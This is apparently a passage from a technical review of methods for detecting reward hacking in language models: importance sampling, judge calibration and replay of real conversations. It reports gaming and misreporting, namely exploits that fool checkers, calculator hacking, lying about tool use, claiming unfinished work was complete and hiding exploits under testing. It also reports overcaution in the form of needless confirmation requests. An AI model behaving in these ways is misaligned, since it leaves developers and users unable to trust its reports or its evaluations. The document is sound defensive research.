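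Roussel reports floor shares of at most 0.05 for the harmless policies, 0.12 for the bad one and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hackers. The withdrawn policy makes this ordering less clear. Its true score did not fall in either repeat, and the copies solved about 77% of their games, far more than the starting model, so it is not hacked by the study's definition. But with a floor share of 0.12 and an ESS of 0.00, it looks much more like the hackers than like the harmless policies. Its floor share differs from the late solver's by only three percentage points, and the study gives no margins of error for these shares.

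The withdrawn policy also suggests that a high floor share may be a sign of the farmer's vocabulary, whether or not using it lowers the true score. That policy learned from the same farming script as the hackers, with the same proxy, and differed from the late solver mainly in switching to normal play slightly earlier. A different proxy might reward an exploit made of familiar words, which floor share might not detect.

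A policy can also have a high floor share when the log covers it well. The logging policy played random words 15% of the time, and in most positions most of the 156 words are unfamiliar. Its own floor share must therefore have been close to the hackers', although its ESS against its own log is 100% by definition. The log contained many unfamiliar words, but rarely the ones a hacker would choose at that point in the game.

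Roussel calls the floor share a candidate pattern, not a detector, and describes two kinds of policy for which it would fail: a hacking policy that uses familiar words, and a harmless policy that prefers unfamiliar ones. Roussel leaves open whether either can exist. The first kind does exist outside Wordle, since the harmful best-of-N policies on GSM8K chose only among the old model's own answers. The withdrawn policy is close to the second kind.

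The measure could still help decide which candidates to check first. A cut-off of 0.10 would have flagged five of the eight policies, four of which had a clearly lower true score. But this cut-off comes from the same eight policies, so its accuracy on new ones is unknown.

The measure would also need a new definition for free text. In Wordle, each word has a known minimum probability under the logging policy, but almost every long response has a tiny probability under any model. Wordle games last at most six turns, far fewer than a typical agent's run, and the weights of harmless policies might collapse too over a longer run. The study used one model and one logging policy, and ran the log test with a single random seed, so the pattern may not be stable even within Wordle.

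### Other tests of distance as a warning

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Wordle study. Two related experiments compared policies directly, without estimating anything from a log.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, produced reward-hacking policies through ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. With five of the proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of these cases the fall was sudden. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy ignored political backlash against restrictions. Larger models learned to impose restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, which kept hospital use and average restrictions low but caused political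 backlash.

In their experiments, hacking often appeared only above a certain model size. Roussel trained only one small model, so the seven failed attempts are weak evidence about what larger models would do with the same proxy.

Pan and colleagues also created a detection task called Polynomaly for the traffic and pandemic simulations. Given a trusted policy of moderate quality, a detector must classify another policy as acceptable or not. Roussel studied a similar problem, but this detector has access to the policies themselves and doesn't depend on a fixed log. Someone could record logs from the trusted policies and use them to test the floor share on hacking policies that nobody scripted.

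*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether distance from a safe policy can be used to rank real improvements above hacks. In each of four small grid worlds, the researchers compared three policies: a safe one, one trained on the flawed reward and one trained on the true reward. They used 1,000 runs to estimate each policy's divergence from the safe one, then scored the policy by its observed reward minus λ times that divergence. They then checked whether any positive λ ranked the true-reward policy above both others.

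Let J be a policy's observed reward and D its divergence from the safe policy, with the subscripts T for the true-reward policy, H for the hacker and S for the safe policy. If the hacker has the highest observed reward and the safe policy the lowest, a suitable λ exists only when

(J_T − J_S) / D_T > (J_H − J_S) / D_H

The real improvement therefore has to gain more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hack does. Across ten random seeds per environment, it often did not, and no penalty strength gave the right ranking.

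In Wordle, the improved policy does better on the same comparison. It gained 0.096 in proxy score over the logging policy, and its ESS of 3% corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 32. The late solver, the hacked policy, gained 0.128, but its ESS of less than 0.5% corresponds to a divergence above 199. The improved policy therefore gained at least four times as much per unit of divergence, so a suitable penalty would have ranked it above the late solver. These divergences are rough because they come from the same collapsed weights. The grid worlds also show that the ranking can reverse when the hack requires a smaller change than the honest improvement.

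## Can importance sampling measure a hack that is still rare?

The hacked policies in the Wordle test had already learned to hack. A developer would rather detect hacking earlier, while a model in training exploits its tests only once in 100,000 attempts. Counting exploits at that rate takes many samples, because 10,000 ordinary responses have only about a 10% chance of containing even one.

Importance sampling can measure a rare hack with fewer responses if the evaluator generates new ones from a *sampler*, a second model built to exploit often, instead of using an existing log. Each response gets the usual weight, which is the tested model's probability of writing it divided by the sampler's. The estimated exploit rate is the total weight of the exploits divided by the number of responses.

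Suppose the sampler produces an exploit in half of its responses, and every exploit is 50,000 times as likely under the sampler as under the tested model. Each exploit then has a weight of 1/50,000. Out of 500 responses, about 250 will be exploits, so the estimated exploit rate will be about 250 / 50,000 / 500, or one in 100,000. The estimate's typical error is 4.5% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling from the tested model would need 50 million responses to be as accurate.

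Here the evaluator can choose a sampler to suit the question and grade its responses straight away, instead of relying on whatever the old model wrote in the log. But the estimate still leaves out any exploit that the sampler does not produce. Suppose the tested model hacks in one of every 100,000 responses, and 90% of its exploits switch off the tests while 10% hard-code the answers. If the sampler only hard-codes, the estimate will be one in a million, ten times too low, and its error will look small because the weights are equal.

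The average weight doesn't reveal this gap because the missing exploits make up only 0.0009% of the tested model's responses, which lowers the average only from 1 to 0.999991.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If the sampler exploits at a rate r and the evaluator draws N responses, then

(typical error / true rate)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r) / r + χ² / r]

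The first part shrinks as the sampler exploits more often. In the second part, χ² compares only the two models' exploits and grows when the sampler favours some kinds of exploit over others. Yang and colleagues warn that estimates of χ² from the sampler's own responses are unreliable, because the sampler rarely writes the exploits that contribute most to it.

### Rare outputs with known probabilities

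Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton ran the models on 4.3 billion random inputs and picked output tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

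The two most accurate methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the chosen token likely. Two other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its tail. These were less accurate, but still better than ordinary sampling.

However, many of the raw estimates were zero, and Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true values. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real evaluator wouldn't have those values. They report that in the same range of probabilities, the search often finds no input that triggers the token, so the estimate is zero.

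Their alternative samples activations instead of inputs, which avoids many of these zeros. It did better than the older activation method in two of three models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer who is worried about missing a hack might reasonably prefer the older method.

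Reward hacking more closely resembles a case where the prompt is fixed and the behaviour appears in only a few of the model's random samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with 313 harmful requests and five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

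The sampler was the tested model with its activations shifted towards compliance. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. To keep the importance weights from collapsing on long responses, the sampler could generate only the opening and the tested model the rest. Because the tested model generates the remaining tokens itself, only the opening affects the weight.

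The reference counts used 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate was five in a trillion. After another model gave the request a harmless rewording, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand. If exploit rates are this sensitive to wording, a rate measured on one version of a coding task may poorly predict the rate on another version.

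Yang and colleagues checked much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate. Their main test used the event that a particular token appeared anywhere in the response. At every step, the model gives that token some probability, even when it writes a different one. They added up these probabilities until the token appeared, so every ordinary response gave useful information. For the rarest events, the resulting reference values had standard errors of about 1%.

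They trained samplers for GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the sampler's training. After training, 128 responses from GPT-2's sampler typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. This is imprecise, but enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

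The conditions were favourable, with responses of at most 50 tokens and a training signal that directly rewarded the sampler for making the chosen token more likely. For reward hacking, the developer would need a signal that covers every important exploit, because no other part of the method can make up for a kind of exploit that the signal misses.

### A test on coding exploits

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling on reward hacking. It used coding problems with two automatic checkers, a faulty one that a particular exploit could fool and one secure against that exploit. A program counted as an exploit if it passed the faulty checker and failed the secure one. Each prompt included a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit.

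EleutherAI tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team taught it to exploit through supervised fine-tuning (training it to imitate example solutions) rather than reinforcement learning, because this allowed many more experiments and made the learning curve more predictable. At several points in training, they measured the exploit rate directly from ordinary responses, usually 64 per problem, and compared it with an importance-sampling estimate. For the estimate, the opening of the reasoning came from a related model that had learned to exploit, and the tested model wrote the rest.

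| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
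| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

The measured rate at step 1 is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap. The estimates came within a small factor of the measured rates only once exploits were common enough to count. The last three estimates exceed 1, so they cannot be valid rates.

An error this large could make a dangerous training run look safe. If a model produces three exploits per billion responses, a run of a million responses has a 0.3% chance of containing any exploit for training to reinforce. At the measured rate, the same run would contain about 290 exploits.

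EleutherAI found a likely cause of the underestimate by searching the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At step 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning. By step 44, only 16.7% of 192 exploits lacked one, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that the checker wrongly accepted. The sampler's openings already leaned towards exploiting, so they missed these accidents, the most common kind of early exploit. A word search can overlook intentions expressed in other words, but this explanation fits the size of the underestimate.

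### Predicting which exploits a model will learn

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and used its slope to predict whether the rate for each kind of exploit would ever pass 10%. The 16 cases were eight kinds of exploit, each in a model trained to exploit and in a control model trained on ordinary material. Six passed 10%, all in the exploit-trained model.

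The measure of success was the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen case that passed 10% has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen case that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 at the first cutoff, after about five training steps, and 1.00 at the second, after about 14. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the openings instead, the AUC was 0.27 and 0.52 at those cutoffs, so the result depends heavily on the sampler.

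EleutherAI considers the task too easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from one that was not. That distinction alone is enough for an AUC of 0.90, since 48 of the 60 pairs compare the two models and guessing would get half of the other 12 right. To reach 1.00, the slopes also had to rank the two exploits that stayed below 10% under the six that passed it, which would happen by chance one time in 28.

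The data also made the two models easy to tell apart, because the training and test exploits were all programming problems in a similar style, whereas the control model's data differed in style, format and content. In a real reinforcement-learning run, hacking and honest behaviour would develop from the same training tasks, and the model might find an exploit that nobody was monitoring.

The model may also have been trained on the exploits used to test it. EleutherAI says that the training and test exploits did not overlap, but its training details list the 611 test problems as the training data. The reported number of passes through the data also fits 611 problems better than the 674 in the training set. If so, it was even easier to predict that the model would learn those exploits.

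The published comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, counting exploits in ordinary responses. By step 15, those responses already contained 56 exploits. Importance sampling was more useful for four kinds of exploit that did not appear in ordinary responses before step 25, because it gave them small positive estimates from the start.

### Estimates without a special sampler

If designed samplers miss accidental exploits, an evaluator can draw every token from the tested model and generate more continuations of the partial responses that look likely to become exploits. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this by pausing generation at intervals. Suppose eight programs are half written, each with a weight of 1/8, and one has started to read the test file. The method might replace it with four copies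 of weight 1/32 and keep four programs drawn from the other seven, each with a weight of 7/32. The weights still sum to 1. All eight programs then continue independently, and the final estimate is the total weight of those that become exploits.

This estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the unfinished responses. It involves no ratios of token probabilities, so long responses don't produce extreme weights. If a reviewer later notices another kind of exploit, the evaluator can estimate its rate without bias from the same responses. The method saves effort only if something in an unfinished response, such as the model's internal activations, helps predict whether it will end in an exploit. An accidental exploit may give no sign until the last few lines of code, in which case copying half-written programs would help little.

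An evaluator can also split a rare event into more common steps. If each of six steps happens one time in ten, given the step before, all six happen one time in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses increasing levels of severity as the steps and needs no access to the model's internals. For reward hacking, the evaluator would need a score for how close a response came to an exploit, which a pass/fail test doesn't provide.

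In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from ordinary evaluations instead. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts. Under their model, the logarithm of that highest probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in a thousand among 1,000, the logarithm has halved, so the forecast is about 3% for 10,000 prompts and 18% for 100,000.

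Most of the tests on dangerous requests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which a model can score in a single pass. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, based on 100 to 1,000 prompts, came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled responses instead. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

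A developer could use the same method to forecast the worst exploit rate across 100,000 coding tasks from measurements on 1,000. But Jones and colleagues assume that the larger set resembles the smaller one and that the model stays the same, whereas reinforcement learning changes it. *SimHack* (2026) argues that the starting model alone cannot predict when hacking will become common, because a model that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and quickly use it more. The timing depends on several parts of the training recipe and can differ between runs of the same recipe.

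## What do fresh responses add to the log?

A developer who can run the new model can send it the logged prompts and have reviewers grade a sample of its answers. This avoids importance weights and gaps in coverage, but the grades may still be wrong.

In the coding example from the first section, the old model passed the tests on 60% of tasks and was correct on 55%. The new model passes on 85% and is correct on 40%. Running the new model on 1,000 logged tasks would estimate its pass rate to within about two points, without any human work. If reviewers then read 100 randomly chosen programs, they would find about 40 correct, with a standard error of five points. The developer would then know that the new model is a hacked policy.

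Small hacks take more reviews to detect. If correctness fell only from 55% to 53%, measuring correctness with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 2,500 reviews. Most developers would want a cheaper grader for most of the answers, and the grades in the log can help them calibrate one.

### The mean residual test

A judge that was accurate on the old model's answers may be wrong about the new model's. Landesberg and Narayan propose a test for this:

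1. Take a sample of the old model's responses with trusted grades, and fit a curve f that converts the cheap judge's score S into the trusted grade Y one would expect.
2. Let the new model answer the prompts, and let the judge score its answers.
3. Buy trusted grades for 50 to 200 of these new answers.
4. For each graded answer, calculate the residual, Y − f(S).
5. Test whether the average residual is zero.

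The test works because the new model's true value is the average of f(S) plus the average residual, so if the average residual is zero, the calibrated judge gives the right average.

In the coding example, the tests are the judge. If no program that fails the tests is correct, a program from the old model that passes has a 0.55 / 0.60 = 92% chance of being correct. Applying that rate to the new model's 85% pass rate predicts that 78% of its programs are correct. The true figure is 40%, so the average residual is −0.38. Even with 20 reviewed programs, the standard error would be about 0.11, small enough to show that the tests now overstate correctness. Those 20 reviews would not be enough to show that correctness had fallen below the old model's 55%, because 40% is only 1.4 standard errors lower.

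Landesberg and Narayan ran the test on the four new policies in their Arena benchmark, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the trusted grader. The copy, the larger model and the reprompted model all passed. The policy instructed to mislead users failed, with an average residual of −0.31 where scores range from 0 to 1.

The published test used GPT-5 grades for 25% of the responses, which would be about 1,240 per policy on the full benchmark. A pass with only 50 grades would be much weaker evidence. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2, the test would miss an average error of 0.05 about three-quarters of the time with 50 grades and about 15% of the time with 200. An error of that size could easily change the order of policies that all score around 0.75.

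When a policy fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating the judge on that policy's responses or reporting no absolute score for it. They write that the failure did not affect the ranking, because the unhelpful policy's corrected score of about 0.48 was still well below the others. But adding back the error of 0.31 gives a judge's score of 0.79, above the others. The figures would be consistent if 0.48 was the judge's estimate and the true score was about 0.17.

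The calibration curve also comes from a limited sample, which adds uncertainty. In tests of the calibrated judge, 95% intervals that left out this uncertainty contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve on many resamples of the data, with a correction for bias, raised that rate to about 95%.

The test is cheap when a language model supplies the trusted grades, but human experts would cost far more. Grading all 25,000 responses with GPT-5 would cost $55. Using GPT-5 for only 250 calibration grades and the cheap judge for the rest would cost $4.05. The test needs 200 more GPT-5 grades for each of the four new policies, and those 800 grades would add about $1.76 in total.

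### How close is this to detecting a hack?

A hacked policy should also produce a negative average residual, because its score is higher than its work deserves. But nobody trained the unhelpful policy against the judge. It was instructed to confuse people, and if it still had the lowest judge score, it was a bad policy rather than a hacked one.

Training against the judge could make the error larger and easier to detect, but it could also produce answers that the trusted grader overrates too. The benchmark's two graders may make some of the same mistakes, and if both overrate an answer by the same amount, the residual is zero.

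A negative residual can also have causes other than reward hacking. In a separate experiment, Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge on pairs of answers, A and B, and then estimated how often people preferred A in a test set where the true rate was about 51%. The estimate was 0.14 too low when A had won 30% of the calibration pairs, and 0.14 too high when A had won 70%. A calibrated but imprecise judge pulls its estimates towards the average of its calibration data, so it tends to overrate any model that is much worse than the old one, even if that model exploits nothing. This may explain part of the −0.31.

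Judges can also favour their own work. When GPT-4o-mini graded programs that it had written itself, the average residual was −0.065.

A model can fail the test and still be an improvement. If the new coding model passed on 85% of tasks and was correct on 60%, the residual would be −0.18, even though the model would be correct more often than the old one. The developer therefore also has to compare the two models' true rewards.

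The judge's errors can also cancel in the average. Suppose the new model hard-codes 5% of its answers, which the judge overrates by 0.9, and writes another 30% in a terse style that the judge underrates by 0.15. These errors contribute −0.045 and +0.045 to the average residual, so it is zero. This can hide hacking on a minority of tasks, but not a hacked policy as defined here, because if the average residual really is zero and the calibrated score has gone up, the true reward has gone up too.

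To find errors that cancel, Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the answers into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each group. With 200 grades, each group would have 20 answers. If the ten hard-coded answers had the highest scores, they would make up half of the top group.

A hacked policy's answers may also score higher than any of the old model's. The old model's grades provide no data at those scores, so the calibration curve gives all of these answers the same grade. A developer should look at them first.

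### How many clean responses are enough?

If reviewers read 300 fresh responses and find no exploit, they can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In general, if n responses contain no exploit, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

| Clean responses | Upper limit on the exploit rate (95% confidence) |
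|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

A limit of 1% is weak for a widely used model, because it allows up to 10,000 exploits per million responses. It also holds only if the reviewers recognise every exploit. If they recognise only half, the limit for 300 responses doubles to 2%.

Reviewers can find more exploits by concentrating on suspicious responses, but finding none is then weaker evidence that exploits are rare. Suppose an automatic scan flags 5% of the responses, and reviewers read 150 flagged and 150 unflagged ones and find no exploits. The exploit rate among the unflagged responses, which make up 95% of the total, could still be as high as 2%. If reviewers had found no exploits in 300 responses chosen at random, the upper limit for all responses would have been 1%.

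### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports how well replay predicted the behaviour of four models in the GPT-5 series. Its list of misaligned behaviours refines one that an OpenAI team published in December 2025.

Researchers sampled user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 20 unwanted behaviours, such as inventing the results of tools or producing disallowed sexual content. After each release, GPT-5 Thinking checked real conversations with the new model for the same behaviours. The data came from about 1.3 million de-identified conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding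 business accounts and conversations with attached files.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, with some errors roughly ten times larger. For disallowed content, replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, was right in 7 of the 13.

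The strictest test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before its release. They revised the forecasts after the release, when they improved the replay software, but had not yet looked at the outcomes. By their chosen measure, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Replay did better mainly where behaviour had changed a lot. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

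| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, which OpenAI classes as reward hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a web search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so reweighting an earlier model's replies could not have measured it. Williams and colleagues found that generating new GPT-5.1 responses to earlier conversations would have revealed it before release. This is a clear advantage of fresh responses, though they ran the check when they already knew about the problem. They describe the result as limited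 evidence because it involves one fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, calculator hacking produced the largest error of all. Replay predicted that it would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about 3.

The replay environment seems to have caused most of this error. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the rates should have matched the measured ones, but they did not for the behaviours with the largest errors. They suspect that the replay software generated responses differently from the live product, and they have since removed this difference. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the replay had matched the live product perfectly. An exploit that uses a tool may depend on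 small details of how the tool behaves, so an imperfect replay is especially likely to miss it.

These comparisons measure how well replay predicts the grader's verdicts. If GPT-5 Thinking overlooks a kind of hack, it will do so before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate. For many misaligned behaviours, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal what the model is doing.

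Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests are, and a model might hide an exploit if it suspects it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including ones for reward hacking, the figure was 99% to 100%.

OpenAI now includes estimates from production-like prompts in its models' safety reports, at least for disallowed content. But replay, like any other random sample, can miss rare behavior. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could measure in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

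Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking in these replays was similar to its real rate, although the conversations were two to three years old. Across all behaviours, the WildChat forecasts had an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the main study's forecasts from recent private data. The errors were about 37 times larger for the behaviours most tied to agents and tools than for the others. Public chat logs may therefore be least useful for settings where a model has the most opportunities to exploit its environment.

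### Agents and environments that have moved on

Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates for chat. For agents, a single step is much less informative. Suppose a coding agent needs 30 steps to set up an exploit. Regenerating step 30 from the old agent's log would probably miss it, because the old agent did not take the 29 steps that prepare for it.

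The new agent therefore has to run the whole task itself. If the developer can restore the original files and tools in an isolated environment, the agent can start from the first prompt. This is often possible for a self-contained programming task. It is harder when the task involved websites, company databases or other people, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to prevent.

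For these cases, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. Commands that needed only the code could actually be run.

GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated versions of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 was also the agent, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar in simulated and real sessions.

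That is encouraging, but an agent with a new exploit is a harder case. Williams and colleagues note that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. If the agent edits a test file, the restored code will respond correctly. But if the exploit depends on a fault in an outside service, the simulator has to reproduce that fault. If it returns the service's normal output instead, the exploit will fail and the agent could look honest.

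### What to record now

Some of these checks are possible only if the log contains the right data. For agents, this includes the state of the code and the result of every tool call. These data made the simulations above more realistic. Calculating importance weights later also requires the token probabilities, saved as the model generates its response.

The most valuable addition for detecting reward hacking is an outcome that isn't used in training. If a coding model trains on unit tests, reviewers could grade a random 1% of its programs. At 100,000 programs a month, that would give 1,000 verdicts, enough to estimate the share of correct programs with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. These verdicts stay useful only if developers don't train on them or repeatedly use them to choose models. Otherwise, a new model may learn to satisfy the reviewers without doing the task.

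Reviewers can also grade a larger share of the suspicious records, as long as the log stores each record's probability of being selected. An analyst can then reweight the verdicts to represent the whole log. The developer chooses these probabilities, so it can avoid extreme weights.

It also helps to include some exploration, or responses that the current model would not usually give. Douglas and colleagues analyse how much exploration a recommender system needs. If its designers know nothing about the rewards or the policies they will later evaluate, choosing every action equally often protects best against the worst case. But this can waste a lot of data. In a simulation with 10,000 actions, the target policy chose among the ten best. A log concentrated on the ten actions with the highest *estimated* rewards gave as accurate a result with 1,000 records as a uniform log did with 100,000.

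When the target policy and the rewards are both known, the best logging probability for an action is proportional to its probability under the target policy times the square root of its chance of success. This formula is risky for anyone looking for hacks, as the three-answer example shows. The new model writes 20% correct programs, 10% wrong ones and 70% exploits. The ideal log for estimating its pass rate would contain 22% correct programs and 78% exploits. For estimating its *correctness*, the log would contain only correct programs, because exploits add nothing to the total. That is efficient only if the designer already knows that the exploits are worthless. If the designer wrongly assumed that some kind of response was worthless, the log would contain no examples of it that could show the mistake.

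Uniform exploration makes no sense for text because almost all token sequences are gibberish. A candidate model can more practically answer a small share of the prompts. If it answers 5% and the old model answers the rest, the candidate's importance weight is π / (0.95μ + 0.05π), which cannot exceed 20, however long the response is. The effective sample size is then at least about 5% of a large log, or 5,000 records out of 100,000. This guarantee covers only the candidate that took part, so a model trained later could still give responses unlike any in the log.

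*When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan et al., 2024) proposes a way to check whether an existing log is good enough to evaluate a particular policy. Its method, DataCOPE, trains many reward models on the log and applies them to the actions that policy would take. More data should help if the models' predictions differ, but more data of the same kind won't help much if the models all predict that the outcome is uncertain.

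They tested this on a rule for allocating donated livers that came into use in 2002, using earlier records to evaluate it and later ones to measure the error. The error had a correlation of 0.71 with the two kinds of uncertainty together, 0.65 with unpredictability alone, and 0.31 with disagreement alone.

DataCOPE could warn a developer that a new model's responses are unfamiliar, but it could miss a hack, because the reward models may all agree on too high a score for an exploit that looks like a correct program. Reviewing a few of the new model's programs could correct this, but training more reward models on the same log would not.
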